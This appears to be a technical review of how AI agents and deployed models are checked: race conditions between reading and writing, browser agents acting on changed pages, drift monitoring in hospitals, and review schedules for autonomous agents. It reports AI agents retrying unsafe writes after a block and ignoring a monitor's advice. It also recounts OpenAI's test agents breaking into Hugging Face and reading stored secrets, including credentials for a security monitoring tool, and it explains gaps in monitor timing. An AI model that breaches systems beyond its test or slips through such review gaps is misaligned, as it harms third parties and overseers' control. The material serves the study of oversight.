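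A designer could combine the two approaches by listing the fields known to be harmless, such as audit notes, and sending the agent back to planning when any other field changes and no condition covers the change. Lyu and colleagues allow for something similar in ATR, which can link a decision to everything the agent read. A change that no precise condition covers then leads to new planning or a block. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a combination, so its rate of needless blocks is unknown.

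A condition can also be useless because it relies on an old value. In one variant, the check read the policy from a cached copy that had not yet refreshed. The check let through every harmful policy change, as if the policy condition had been missing.

Asking a separate permission service just before the write has a similar weakness. In the forced races, every permission withdrawn after the service had answered led to an unsafe write. The refund limit could cause the same problem if it is stored apart from the order, because lowering the limit doesn't change the order's version. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend that the database check the policy's version in the same step as the order's. Where that is impossible, they recommend using a reservation that keeps the permission valid until the write is done, and taking no irreversible action without one.

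Even adding a missing condition may not be enough. For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues added the condition that no job refers to the file. This worked if the new reference was already saved when the deletion began, but when saving the reference overlapped with the deletion, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials. It read the list of references at the start, waited for the other program to finish, and then proceeded using the old list.

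The repair that worked makes both programs lock the file's record before they do anything else, so the deletion reads the list only after the other program has finished. This prevented all the unsafe deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds. It works only if every program that adds references also locks the record first.

### Races at ordinary times

In normal use, few changes fall between a check and a write. The researchers therefore also let changes arrive at random while four agents worked, with a pause of 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between an agent's read and its write. In the busiest setting, sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second. When the pause was 0.3 seconds and only a tenth of the changes were harmless, 66 per cent of unchecked writes were unsafe.

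The separate earlier check, which had failed in 45.5 per cent of the forced races, was unsafe in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts in any of these settings. It ran after the pause, so the gap between the check and the write lasted less than a millisecond. This may be good enough for a change that is easy to undo. The conditional write has no such gap and is about as fast, so there is little reason to prefer a separate check where the database supports conditional writes.

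In the timed tests, a version check needlessly blocked few attempts when only one program was making changes. With the longer pause, it needlessly blocked 0.5 to 5.8 per cent of attempts, depending on the share of harmless changes. With sixteen programs, this rose to between 4.8 and 45.5 per cent. At the top of that range, agents safely completed 33.5 per cent of attempts with the version check and 77.8 per cent with the condition check. Real agents often think for much longer than 0.3 seconds, so a version check would block even more attempts on equally busy records.

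The whole-database check needlessly blocked more than 90 per cent of attempts even when only one program was making changes, partly because unrelated preparatory writes also changed its counter. It is practically unusable when several agents share a database.

### Retrying after a block

An agent whose write fails may try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four models 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had caused a block and no retry was safe. They varied the message that followed the block.

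| Message after the block | Agents that tried the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

An outdated copy was especially harmful when the action had already succeeded but the copy didn't show it yet. In those cases, 81.9 per cent of agents with the outdated copy tried to repeat the action.

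A condition check would also block these retries, however often the agent tries, but a version check might not. If the agent rereads the record at version 18 and retries with that version number, the versions match even though validation has failed. The runtime can't prevent this by storing the version number itself, because the agent has now read version 18.

The rate of unsafe retries varied widely between models. When given the current record and a message that only the version had changed, Llama-3.2-3B made unsafe retries in 86.7 per cent of its responses, compared with 1.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Most of the reduction in unsafe retries came from returning the current record and explaining that a safety condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced them by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

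### Web pages that change while the agent decides

A web page has no equivalent of the conditional write, so an agent that works through a browser or a desktop always has some gap between its last look and its click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites. Every agent failed on at least one type of change made between reading a page and acting on it. Three agents handled moving buttons and pop-ups because they identify a button by its place in the page's code. If the button disappears, their click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The other agents click on screen coordinates or fail in similar ways. No agent handled a price rising above the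 user's limit or a login code expiring, because the button was still there. A hostile website could also exploit the gap between reading and acting to redirect an agent's actions.

Their defence records changes to the page's structure, text and layout from the moment the agent reads it, and checks this record just before the agent acts. If anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested it on one of the agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The share of cases in which the agent acted wrongly fell from 100 per cent to zero, whereas a warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. Five of 2,000 deliberate attempts to exploit that gap succeeded.

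This defence works like a version check on the whole page. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a refreshed advertisement can still stop a safe click. All 14 cases involved changes that could mislead the agent, so a program that cancelled every action would also have scored zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence causes unnecessary pauses but don't report how often. The agent might rarely be able to click on a page that changes frequently, such as a busy news page.

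Other designs react to fewer changes. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a program that confirms the identity of the target element before acting on it. For clicks at screen coordinates, the program compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If the arrangement has changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. A change inside a window would not block the click, whether it is irrelevant, such as a new advertisement, or important, such as a new price.

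Su and colleagues use a small model to monitor the screen while the main model reasons. The small model checks fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target button is still visible, and can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel its action. This keeps the agent from spending time on a plan for a screen that has since changed. Success on 49 web tasks with changing pages rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent, a gain of only about two tasks. The conditions are the same for every task, so the small model would probably miss a price rising above the user's limit if the button beside it stayed the same.

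Another way to shorten the gap is to remove the model's thinking time. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office, travel and banking tasks and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two of the agent's tool calls. They merged risky pairs of calls into one, which cut the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Combined with rewritten instructions and automatic detection of risky pairs, merging reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight tasks to five. The detection found only 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The model also cannot read the first result of a merged call before the second call runs, so merging suits only decisions that a fixed rule can make.

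Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. An agent could then ask the browser to click "buy" only if the button is the same one and the displayed price is still $500. This would bring conditional writes to web pages, but the browser could check only what the page shows. If the price has changed on the shop's server and the page has not refreshed, the shop itself has to compare its current price with the one the agent agreed to.

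## Tracking a deployed model through its average accuracy

A hospital can't check a prediction about a patient until the outcome is known. Overseers of predictive models therefore usually watch a trailing average of the model's accuracy. Each time an outcome comes in, a program marks the earlier prediction as right or wrong, recomputes the accuracy over the last few hundred cases and raises an alarm if it is too low. This is meant to catch *drift*, a change in patients, equipment or treatment that makes a once-accurate model worse.

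The delay before outcomes are known depends on the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives delays of several days for most credit-card fraud, months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for clinical predictions. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the delay is 30 days. The outcome for a patient who returns on day 3 is known early, but if a program counted such cases immediately, its newest outcomes would include only patients who returned, so it has to wait 30 days for every patient.

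### A fall from 0.90 to 0.80

Suppose such a model has been right 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy suddenly drops to 80 per cent. The averaging window holds 500 cases, and the alarm sounds below 0.87. After n cases from the worse period, the expected average is

0.90 − 0.10 × n/500

which reaches 0.87 at n = 150. At 50 patients a day, 150 cases take three days, and their outcomes arrive 30 days later, so the average crosses the alarm level on about day 33. Chance can move this by a day or two. By then the model has made predictions for 1,650 patients, about 165 of them wrong because of the fall.

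As with the power meter, a shorter window detects the fall sooner but raises more false alarms.

| Window | Expected crossing | Chance that an unchanged model is below 0.87 at any one check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | day 31 | 12% |
| 250 cases | day 32 | 6% |
| 500 cases | day 33 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 cases | day 36 | 0.1% |

Lengthening the window from 100 to 1,000 cases moves the crossing only from day 31 to day 36, and it makes a false reading about a hundred times rarer. If outcomes arrived the next day, the same change would move the crossing from day 2 to day 7, which is a much worse trade-off. An overseer can therefore use a long window when outcomes arrive very late, because it adds relatively little to the delay.

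### A failing group inside a steady average

Now suppose accuracy stays at 0.90 for most patients but drops to 0.50 for a group that makes up 5 per cent of them. The overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88

so the expected average never reaches the alarm level. For the group, the model has become as good as a coin toss.

The alarm would sometimes go off, because with a true accuracy of 0.88, random variation puts the 500-case average below 0.87 at about 22 per cent of checks. But an investigator who saw an average of 0.868 one week and 0.885 the next would probably attribute the low one to noise.

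A separate average for the group works much better. At 2.5 group members a day, a window of 25 cases covers ten days. With an alarm below 0.70, the expected average crosses that level after 13 cases, on about day 35, and an unchanged model would be below it at only 0.2 per cent of checks. If the overseer watches 20 such groups, at least one gives a false alarm at about 4.5 per cent of checks. An alarm level of 0.70 would also usually miss a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 within one group.

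*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each clinical centre that uses a shared model, so that averaging across centres doesn't hide a change at one of them. Its evidence so far comes from simulation.

### Adding up evidence instead of averaging it

A trailing average gives the same weight to a case from before the fall as to one from after it. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) method, which dates from 1954, instead keeps a running score that grows while the model does worse than expected:

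S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + c − x(t))

Here x(t) is 1 if prediction t was right and 0 if it was wrong, and c is an accuracy level between healthy and unacceptable. With c = 0.85, each right prediction lowers the score by 0.15 and each wrong one raises it by 0.85. The score can't go below zero, so a long period of high accuracy can't hide a later drop. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold h.

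The score tends to fall by 0.05 per case at an accuracy of 0.90 and to rise by 0.05 per case at 0.80. The following figures are approximate.

| Threshold h | Cases needed to detect the fall to 0.80 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 1,000 cases (3 weeks) |
| 6 | 100 | 6,000 cases (4 months) |
| 8 | 140 | 37,000 cases (2 years) |

Raising the CUSUM threshold by 2 adds about 40 cases to the detection delay but makes false alarms roughly one-sixth as frequent. The 500-case average, checked daily, would give a false alarm about twice a year. CUSUM with a threshold of 8 detects the fall in accuracy about as fast, with a quarter as many false alarms.

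It can't shorten the 30 days, though, so the alarm still comes on about day 33. The overseer also has to choose c in advance. If accuracy fell to 0.86, the score would still tend to drift downwards, and the alarm would go off only by chance. The score also doesn't show how accurate the model is now.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

All of this assumes that the outcome shows whether the prediction was right, which may not be true if doctors act on the prediction. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return to hospital without extra care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for all 100, and only 30 return. The share of flagged patients who return is now 30% instead of 60%, so the model looks much worse, although it is as good as before. If doctors later stopped acting on the flags, the model would seem to improve.

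*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a readmission model. One correction uses the flagged patients who don't get a follow-up. If a random quarter of the flagged patients go without one, the hospital counts each of them four times so that they represent all the flagged patients. In practice, the chance of a follow-up differs between patients, so the hospital has to either assign follow-ups partly at random or estimate each patient's chance from its records.

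The correction becomes unreliable when doctors follow the model closely, so a trusted model is especially hard to monitor this way. If only 2 per cent of flagged patients go without a follow-up, each of those patients counts 50 times, and a few people determine the result.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve variants of a sudden change after 500 patients and compared several CUSUM charts. They set the alarm thresholds to allow a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients, which is close to what h = 8 gives in the example above. An uncorrected chart detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, but only because acting on the flags had already made the model look worse before the change. In other variants it was among the slowest.

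The most sensitive of the corrected charts checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, given the care each patient received. This chart needs no weights, but its alarms are harder to interpret because they may reflect a small group for which the model was never well calibrated. The next most sensitive chart tracked either overall or group accuracy, depending on how many patients the change affected and whether they matched a group chosen in advance.

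The mathematical setup treats each patient's outcome as known before the next patient arrives. With a real readmission model, every detection would take 30 days longer.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that such charts show that performance has changed but not by how much. In their own simulations, the apparent share of flagged patients who had the outcome was off by about 65 per cent when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The model itself had not changed. They estimate the true share as

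true share = observed share − (model's effect on the overall outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

If the 100 flagged patients come from a group of 1,000, the follow-ups prevented 30 returns per 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.03. The formula then gives the correct value, 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60. But if the hospital estimated that the follow-ups had prevented only 20 returns, it would get 0.50 and conclude that a sound model had lost ten percentage points. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can rule out that some unrecorded factor has biased that estimate.

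If the model affects care only through its flags, the share of unflagged patients who stay well is unbiased, so a hospital can track it with an ordinary average, without correction. Tracking it would show whether the model had begun to miss patients, but not whether it was flagging too many.

### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows late outcomes making an alarm practically useless. In the simulation, a model predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment, and its precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. If outcomes are known instantly, an alarm for a drop of more than 5 per cent sounds soon after the decline begins. If outcomes take a week, it sounds several time steps later, with each step lasting 1.7 days. With realistic delays of months to years, it never sounds during the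 simulation. This is partly because of when the simulation ended, since no alarm can sound before the first affected outcome is known.

An overseer can also monitor signals that are available immediately, such as the model's inputs. In the same simulation, monitors of the 22 input features gave no reliable warning. Input monitors can fail this way whenever the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs look the same.

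Another option is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is on average 90 per cent sure of its predictions and its confidence has been well calibrated, about 90 per cent of them should be right. But if a change lowers accuracy to 80 per cent and the model's confidence stays the same, the estimate remains at 90. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic in this situation.

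*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies CUSUM charts to the outputs of commercial programs that read chest X-rays. A chart signals when a program starts to report a finding more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex. A flu season could trigger a signal even if the program had no fault. But ten extra missed findings and ten extra false ones would leave the total unchanged, so the chart would not signal. The service kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to analyse the signals there. With the same limit, a hospital that waits more than 30 days for outcomes would delete its predictions before it could check them.

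People can also supply the missing answers sooner. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses programs that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which removes the usual comparison between two readers. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays.

How soon the alarm sounds depends on how many X-rays radiologists re-read. If they re-read 5 of 50 X-rays a day and report the next day, collecting the 150 cases from the first example takes 30 days, and the average crosses the alarm level on day 31. This is hardly better than waiting 30 days for every outcome. CUSUM with a threshold of 6 needs about 100 cases, so it would sound the alarm on day 21. If radiologists re-read 15 X-rays a day, CUSUM would sound the alarm on about day 8.

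### Drift-to-Action on tissue images

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines immediate signals with outcomes that arrive later. Its program, Drift2Act, compares recent inputs with earlier ones and tracks how uncertain the model is. It also requests the true answers for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If that limit exceeds 20 per cent, the program hands cases to people and then restores an older version of the model or retrains it.

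One test used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, some showing tumours. One image arrived at each step, and the source switched from one hospital to another. Each true answer arrived 50 steps after it was requested. The costs are in the paper's own units.

| Method | Steps to first alarm | Steps to recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 18 | 74 | 58.0 |
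| Retrain on a schedule | 35 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Hand over uncertain cases only | 24 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Drift2Act without the error limit | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Full Drift2Act | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

The full program raised its first alarm after 20 steps, before any true answer from the new hospital could have arrived, so the alarm must have come from the images and the model's uncertainty. Consistent with this, increasing the delay from 0 to 100 steps slowed detection only from 20 to 21 steps, but slowed recovery from 54 to 78. Images from a new hospital differ visibly in staining and scanning, which makes this drift easier to spot than the drift in the mental-health simulation.

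The recovery times deserve less trust. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery as the point when the error rate returns to 20 per cent or less, and they count every step above that level as a violation. They report no violations for the full program, so its recovery time should be zero, but they report 62. The other rows have the same problem, so they must have computed at least one of the two measures differently from its definition.

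The upper limit on the error rate is itself a stale average, taken over a window of 1,024 cases that ends 50 steps in the past. If the error rate jumped from 10 to 30 per cent, the average would reach 20 per cent only after the window had taken in 512 cases from after the jump, on top of the 50-step delay. The limit includes a margin for uncertainty, so it reacts sooner but is also hard to satisfy. With 64 answers, the most the program requests in one step, the published formula adds about 30 percentage points, so even a perfect model would fail. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent would need about 850 answers to pass. The experiments presumably pooled answers from many steps or used a tighter margin.

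To ease the trade-off between lag and noise, Lamaakal and colleagues suggest adjusting the window's length during operation.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring for drift. In September 2025 it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect, assess and mitigate changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from In Compliance Magazine, also lists what should trigger a response and what the response should be among the topics. But the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it doesn't oblige manufacturers to use any particular window,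 alarm level or maximum delay.

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also sets no current expectations, but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model underneath it. Comments are open until 19 October 2026, and the agency has received more than 500 so far, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

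Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper also considers whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. How safe that would be depends partly on how late outcomes arrive. In the readmission example, a monitor that works exactly as designed raises an alarm only after 1,650 patients have passed through. If outcomes arrived a year late, the number would be about 18,400.

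## Reviewing autonomous agents after they have acted

A hospital's readmission model makes 50 predictions a day, and a doctor decides how to act on each one, whereas an autonomous agent can carry out 50 actions itself in a few minutes. The agent's overseers therefore have to choose when to review its actions as well as how.

*Blocking review* holds an action until a person or program clears it. *Parallel review* examines actions while the agent keeps working. *Periodic review* looks at a batch of past actions at set intervals, such as every 50 actions or once a day. Overseers can combine these, since a periodic review may pause the agent or run in parallel with it.

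### From a bad action to the alarm

Suppose a coding agent acts every 5 seconds. After every 50 actions, a monitoring program starts a check that takes 40 seconds, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. In the worst case, the agent's first action after a check starts is a bad one. The agent takes 49 more actions before the next check starts and 8 more while it runs. When the alarm sounds, the agent has taken 57 actions since the bad one, and almost five minutes have passed.

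With k actions between checks, a check time of c seconds and s seconds per action, the worst case is

further actions = (k − 1) + c/s

Halving the time each check takes would reduce the worst case by only 4 actions, while checking every 25 actions would reduce it by 25. If the program already checks every 5 actions, the worst case is 4 + 8 = 12 actions, and making the check faster helps more than checking more often.

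The following table compares five ways to review a job of 500 actions, which takes 42 minutes without review.

| Review | Checks | Further actions before the alarm, at most | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every action | 500 | 0 | 6 h 15 min |
| Check every action in parallel | 500 | 8 | 42 min |
| Pause for a check every 50 actions | 10 | 49 | 48 min |
| Check every 50 actions in parallel | 10 | 57 | 42 min |
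| Hold only the riskiest 2% of actions | 10 | 0 for held actions, no limit for the rest | 48 min |

Holding the riskiest 2 per cent of actions takes as much time as pausing every 50 actions, but it stops a bad action before it happens, provided that the program flags the action as risky. If it doesn't, nobody checks the action. A periodic check eventually covers every action, though a daily one could let the agent take more than 17,000 actions first.

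### Wink: advice while the agent keeps working

Meta uses a parallel check for its internal coding agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a second language model reads the agent's record at fixed intervals to see whether the agent has departed from the user's instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused tools. In a sample of nearly 43,000 sessions, about 29 per cent contained at least one of these problems.

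The agent never waits for Wink. After each action, the software that runs the agent looks for a finished check and adds advice to the agent's conversation if the check found a problem. The advice can't undo an action or stop the next one.

The agent recovered 90.9 per cent of the time in sessions where Wink stepped in once, and 79.1 per cent of the time in sessions where it stepped in repeatedly. Another language model judged whether the agent had recovered. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand and found that about one in seven of its "recovered" verdicts was wrong. Correcting for that error rate lowers the 90.9 per cent to about 78 per cent, before adding any recoveries that the judge missed.

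The grouping also biases the higher figure upward, because an agent that recovers after the first piece of advice is less likely to need a second. Some agents would have recovered without advice. Nanda and colleagues noticed that advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

Comparisons of sessions with and without advice are better evidence. In one comparison, Wink checked two random sets of sessions every five steps but gave advice in only one set. It found trouble in 18.6 per cent of checks without advice and 15.1 per cent with it. The researchers treated these checks as independent in their significance test, although each session contributed about five, so the result is less certain than their p-value suggests.

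Meta also switched Wink on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent, and engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often. These averages include the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the benefit in troubled sessions was probably larger. Even so, the live test is evidence of a modest improvement, much smaller than a 90 per cent recovery rate might suggest.

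### Cadence: checking more often after trouble

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) criticises Wink for checking agents at a fixed interval, because a struggling agent then gets no more attention than one that is doing well. It also criticises Wink for letting the agent continue during a check, since a serious mistake may become impossible to repair in that time.

To test the first criticism, they used 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from open-source Python projects. An agent without a monitor solved 145 and failed 155. They then reran all the tasks with a monitor giving advice at different intervals. On the tasks it had failed, the agent solved 37 with checks every 3 steps but only 22 with checks every 15. On the tasks it had solved, it succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time at every interval, so frequent checks there mostly added computation. However,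 they grouped the tasks by the results of a single run, and a rerun without a monitor would probably also have moved some tasks between groups.

Their program, Cadence, pauses the agent before its next step. A language model reads the recent record and the proposed action, then either lets the action proceed with some advice or discards it and has the agent try again. The first check comes at step 5. The interval between checks grows by two steps each time Cadence lets an action proceed, up to a maximum of 20, and returns to five whenever it discards one.

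An agent that stays on track is therefore checked at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. If it makes a serious mistake at step 33, Cadence doesn't check it for another 12 steps. The Freshness-Bounded Shield had a similar weakness, because a long calm period made it accept older approvals.

Wang and colleagues tested Cadence on two coding agents, mini-swe-agent and Moatless. They compared it with advice given at fixed intervals and with LivePlan, a monitor that intervenes when written rules detect a loop or a stalled phase.

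| Monitor | Tasks solved by mini-swe-agent | Tasks solved by Moatless | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% | none |
| Advice every 3 steps | 33.3% | 33.0% | 20.8 and 9.1 |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.0% | 30.7% | 10.1 and 4.6 |
| Advice every 7 steps | 26.3% | 31.0% | 6.0 and 3.5 |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 35.3% | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% | 5.9 and 4.0 |

The last column gives the two agents in the same order. Cadence solved the most tasks with both agents, though its lead over LivePlan with Moatless could be due to chance.

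More of the gain seems to come from discarding bad steps than from the changing interval. When Cadence could still discard steps but checked every 5 steps, mini-swe-agent solved 42.0 per cent of tasks, practically the same as with the full program. Checking every 3 steps raised this to 45.7 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance. When Cadence could only give advice, the rate fell to 35.0 per cent. The changing interval mainly reduces the number of checks. The full program needed 5.9 per task, compared with 8.0 when checking every 5 steps and 12.5 when checking every 3.

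The results don't settle the second criticism, that the agent keeps working during a check. Wang and colleagues paused the agent for the fixed-interval monitors in the table, which the real Wink doesn't do, so that variation in response times wouldn't affect the comparison. Testing the same monitor with and without the pause would show how much harm is done by the steps taken during a check. Wang and colleagues measured overhead in tokens and steps, so the time agents spent waiting is unknown. If each check took 40 seconds, Cadence would add about four minutes to an average mini-swe-agent task.

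Part of the improvement probably came from a strong model helping a weaker one, since the monitor ran on GPT-5.2 and the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence raised the success rate by only 4.7 percentage points, from 48.3 to 53.0 per cent. That agent also finished in about half as many steps, so the monitor had fewer chances to check it.

Short tasks can escape periodic review. Of the 284 failures Wang and colleagues examined, 23 came from runs that ended before the first check. A failed bug fix in a test does no damage, but an agent with access to live systems could do harm in its first four steps.

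### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives the times of the main events.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline |
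| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

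The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, just over eight days before the alert of 19 July. Later activity inside OpenAI triggered that alert, and this activity did not contribute to the attack. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Its own security team and agents detected and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. According to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on Hugging Face's account, the company cut off access on 13 July. That was about two days after the intruding agents first got in.

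The eight days involved more than a failure to detect. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and responders correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A faster alarm would have helped that day only if it had also changed that decision. An internal team had noticed related behaviour around 26 May, and OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

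On 19 July, the first attempts to stop the tests came five and a half hours after the alert. An agent that acts every 5 seconds takes about 4,000 actions in that time. At 14:43, nearly three hours before the shutdown began, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

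Disclosure was quick by comparison. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public one day later. Late detection and late disclosure need different remedies. If a law required companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, OpenAI would have met the deadline with two weeks to spare. It would also have met it if the discovery had taken until October. A deadline that starts at discovery limits only the delay in disclosure. It could even favour companies that monitor less, because they discover fewer incidents to report.

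An outside investigation covers the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response of 19 to 21 July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an online version of the same report, gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July, so the times for OpenAI's response come from its own account.

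### OpenAI's new response times

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, and gave less attention to research runs such as the hacking tests. The company now aims to monitor every use in which a model has access to tools. Its monitors examine the model's written reasoning, its actions and sequences of activity.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In that hour, an agent acting every 5 seconds can take 720 actions, and a hundred such agents can take 72,000. The hour doesn't include the time before the monitor finds the problem.

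On 19 July, these limits would have led to a pause by 13:03 at the latest, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. They might have mattered even more on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, so staff couldn't have dismissed it as false, and the new rule would have required a pause if they had classed it as severe.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its search for this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. The claim also covers only whether the team would have been paged, not whether it would have acted, and in June the company already had an alert two weeks ahead.

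Another remaining weakness is that a page may go unanswered. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically when that happens. Similarly, Meta's servers fall back to a safe power limit when the controller's messages stop.

### Which actions are worth holding

OpenAI also offers a form of blocking review in Codex, its coding agent. Before a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the call and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. The recordings can't show how the agents would have reacted to a block. They also don't measure how often the reviewer would flag harmless actions, because OpenAI chose runs already known to be dangerous.

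Whether to hold an action depends on the harm that a later review could no longer undo. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, q the share of harmful actions the check catches, H the harm that can't be undone and C the cost of the delay. Holding is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the check catches 90 per cent of these, and each check delays the agent by 40 seconds. Then H has to exceed about 1,100 times the delay, or roughly 12 hours of the agent's time. Deleting a customer's only backup is far above this threshold, but a bad edit that takes ten minutes to reverse is well below it, so parallel review is enough for the edit. If the action already looks suspicious and its probability of harm, p, is one in 20, the threshold falls to about 15 minutes.

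Review by people takes more time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large software organisations were already short of reviewers before agents began proposing changes. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval for one action in 50, which comes up after about four minutes of work, and each approval takes two minutes. A single agent with its own reviewer works for four minutes and then waits for two. When ten such agents share one reviewer, each gets a turn only every 20 minutes, so four minutes of work takes 20. Some approvals will also have expired by the time the agent can use them.

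Reducing the number of held actions is therefore often better than asking people to review faster. But a reviewer must also be able to stop the action by objecting. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent free to proceed. Wink is advisory. Meta's researchers examined a sample of agents that had not recovered and found that 37 per cent had ignored its advice.

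Blocking review can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. One request for a file may look harmless, but 200 in an hour would not. Reviewing each request separately gives no reason to stop any of them, so an overseer who holds the few irreversible actions for approval still needs to review the whole record, either while the agent works or at intervals. The intervals can be longer if the agent works on a copy that someone can restore, and should be short if it can affect other people's systems.
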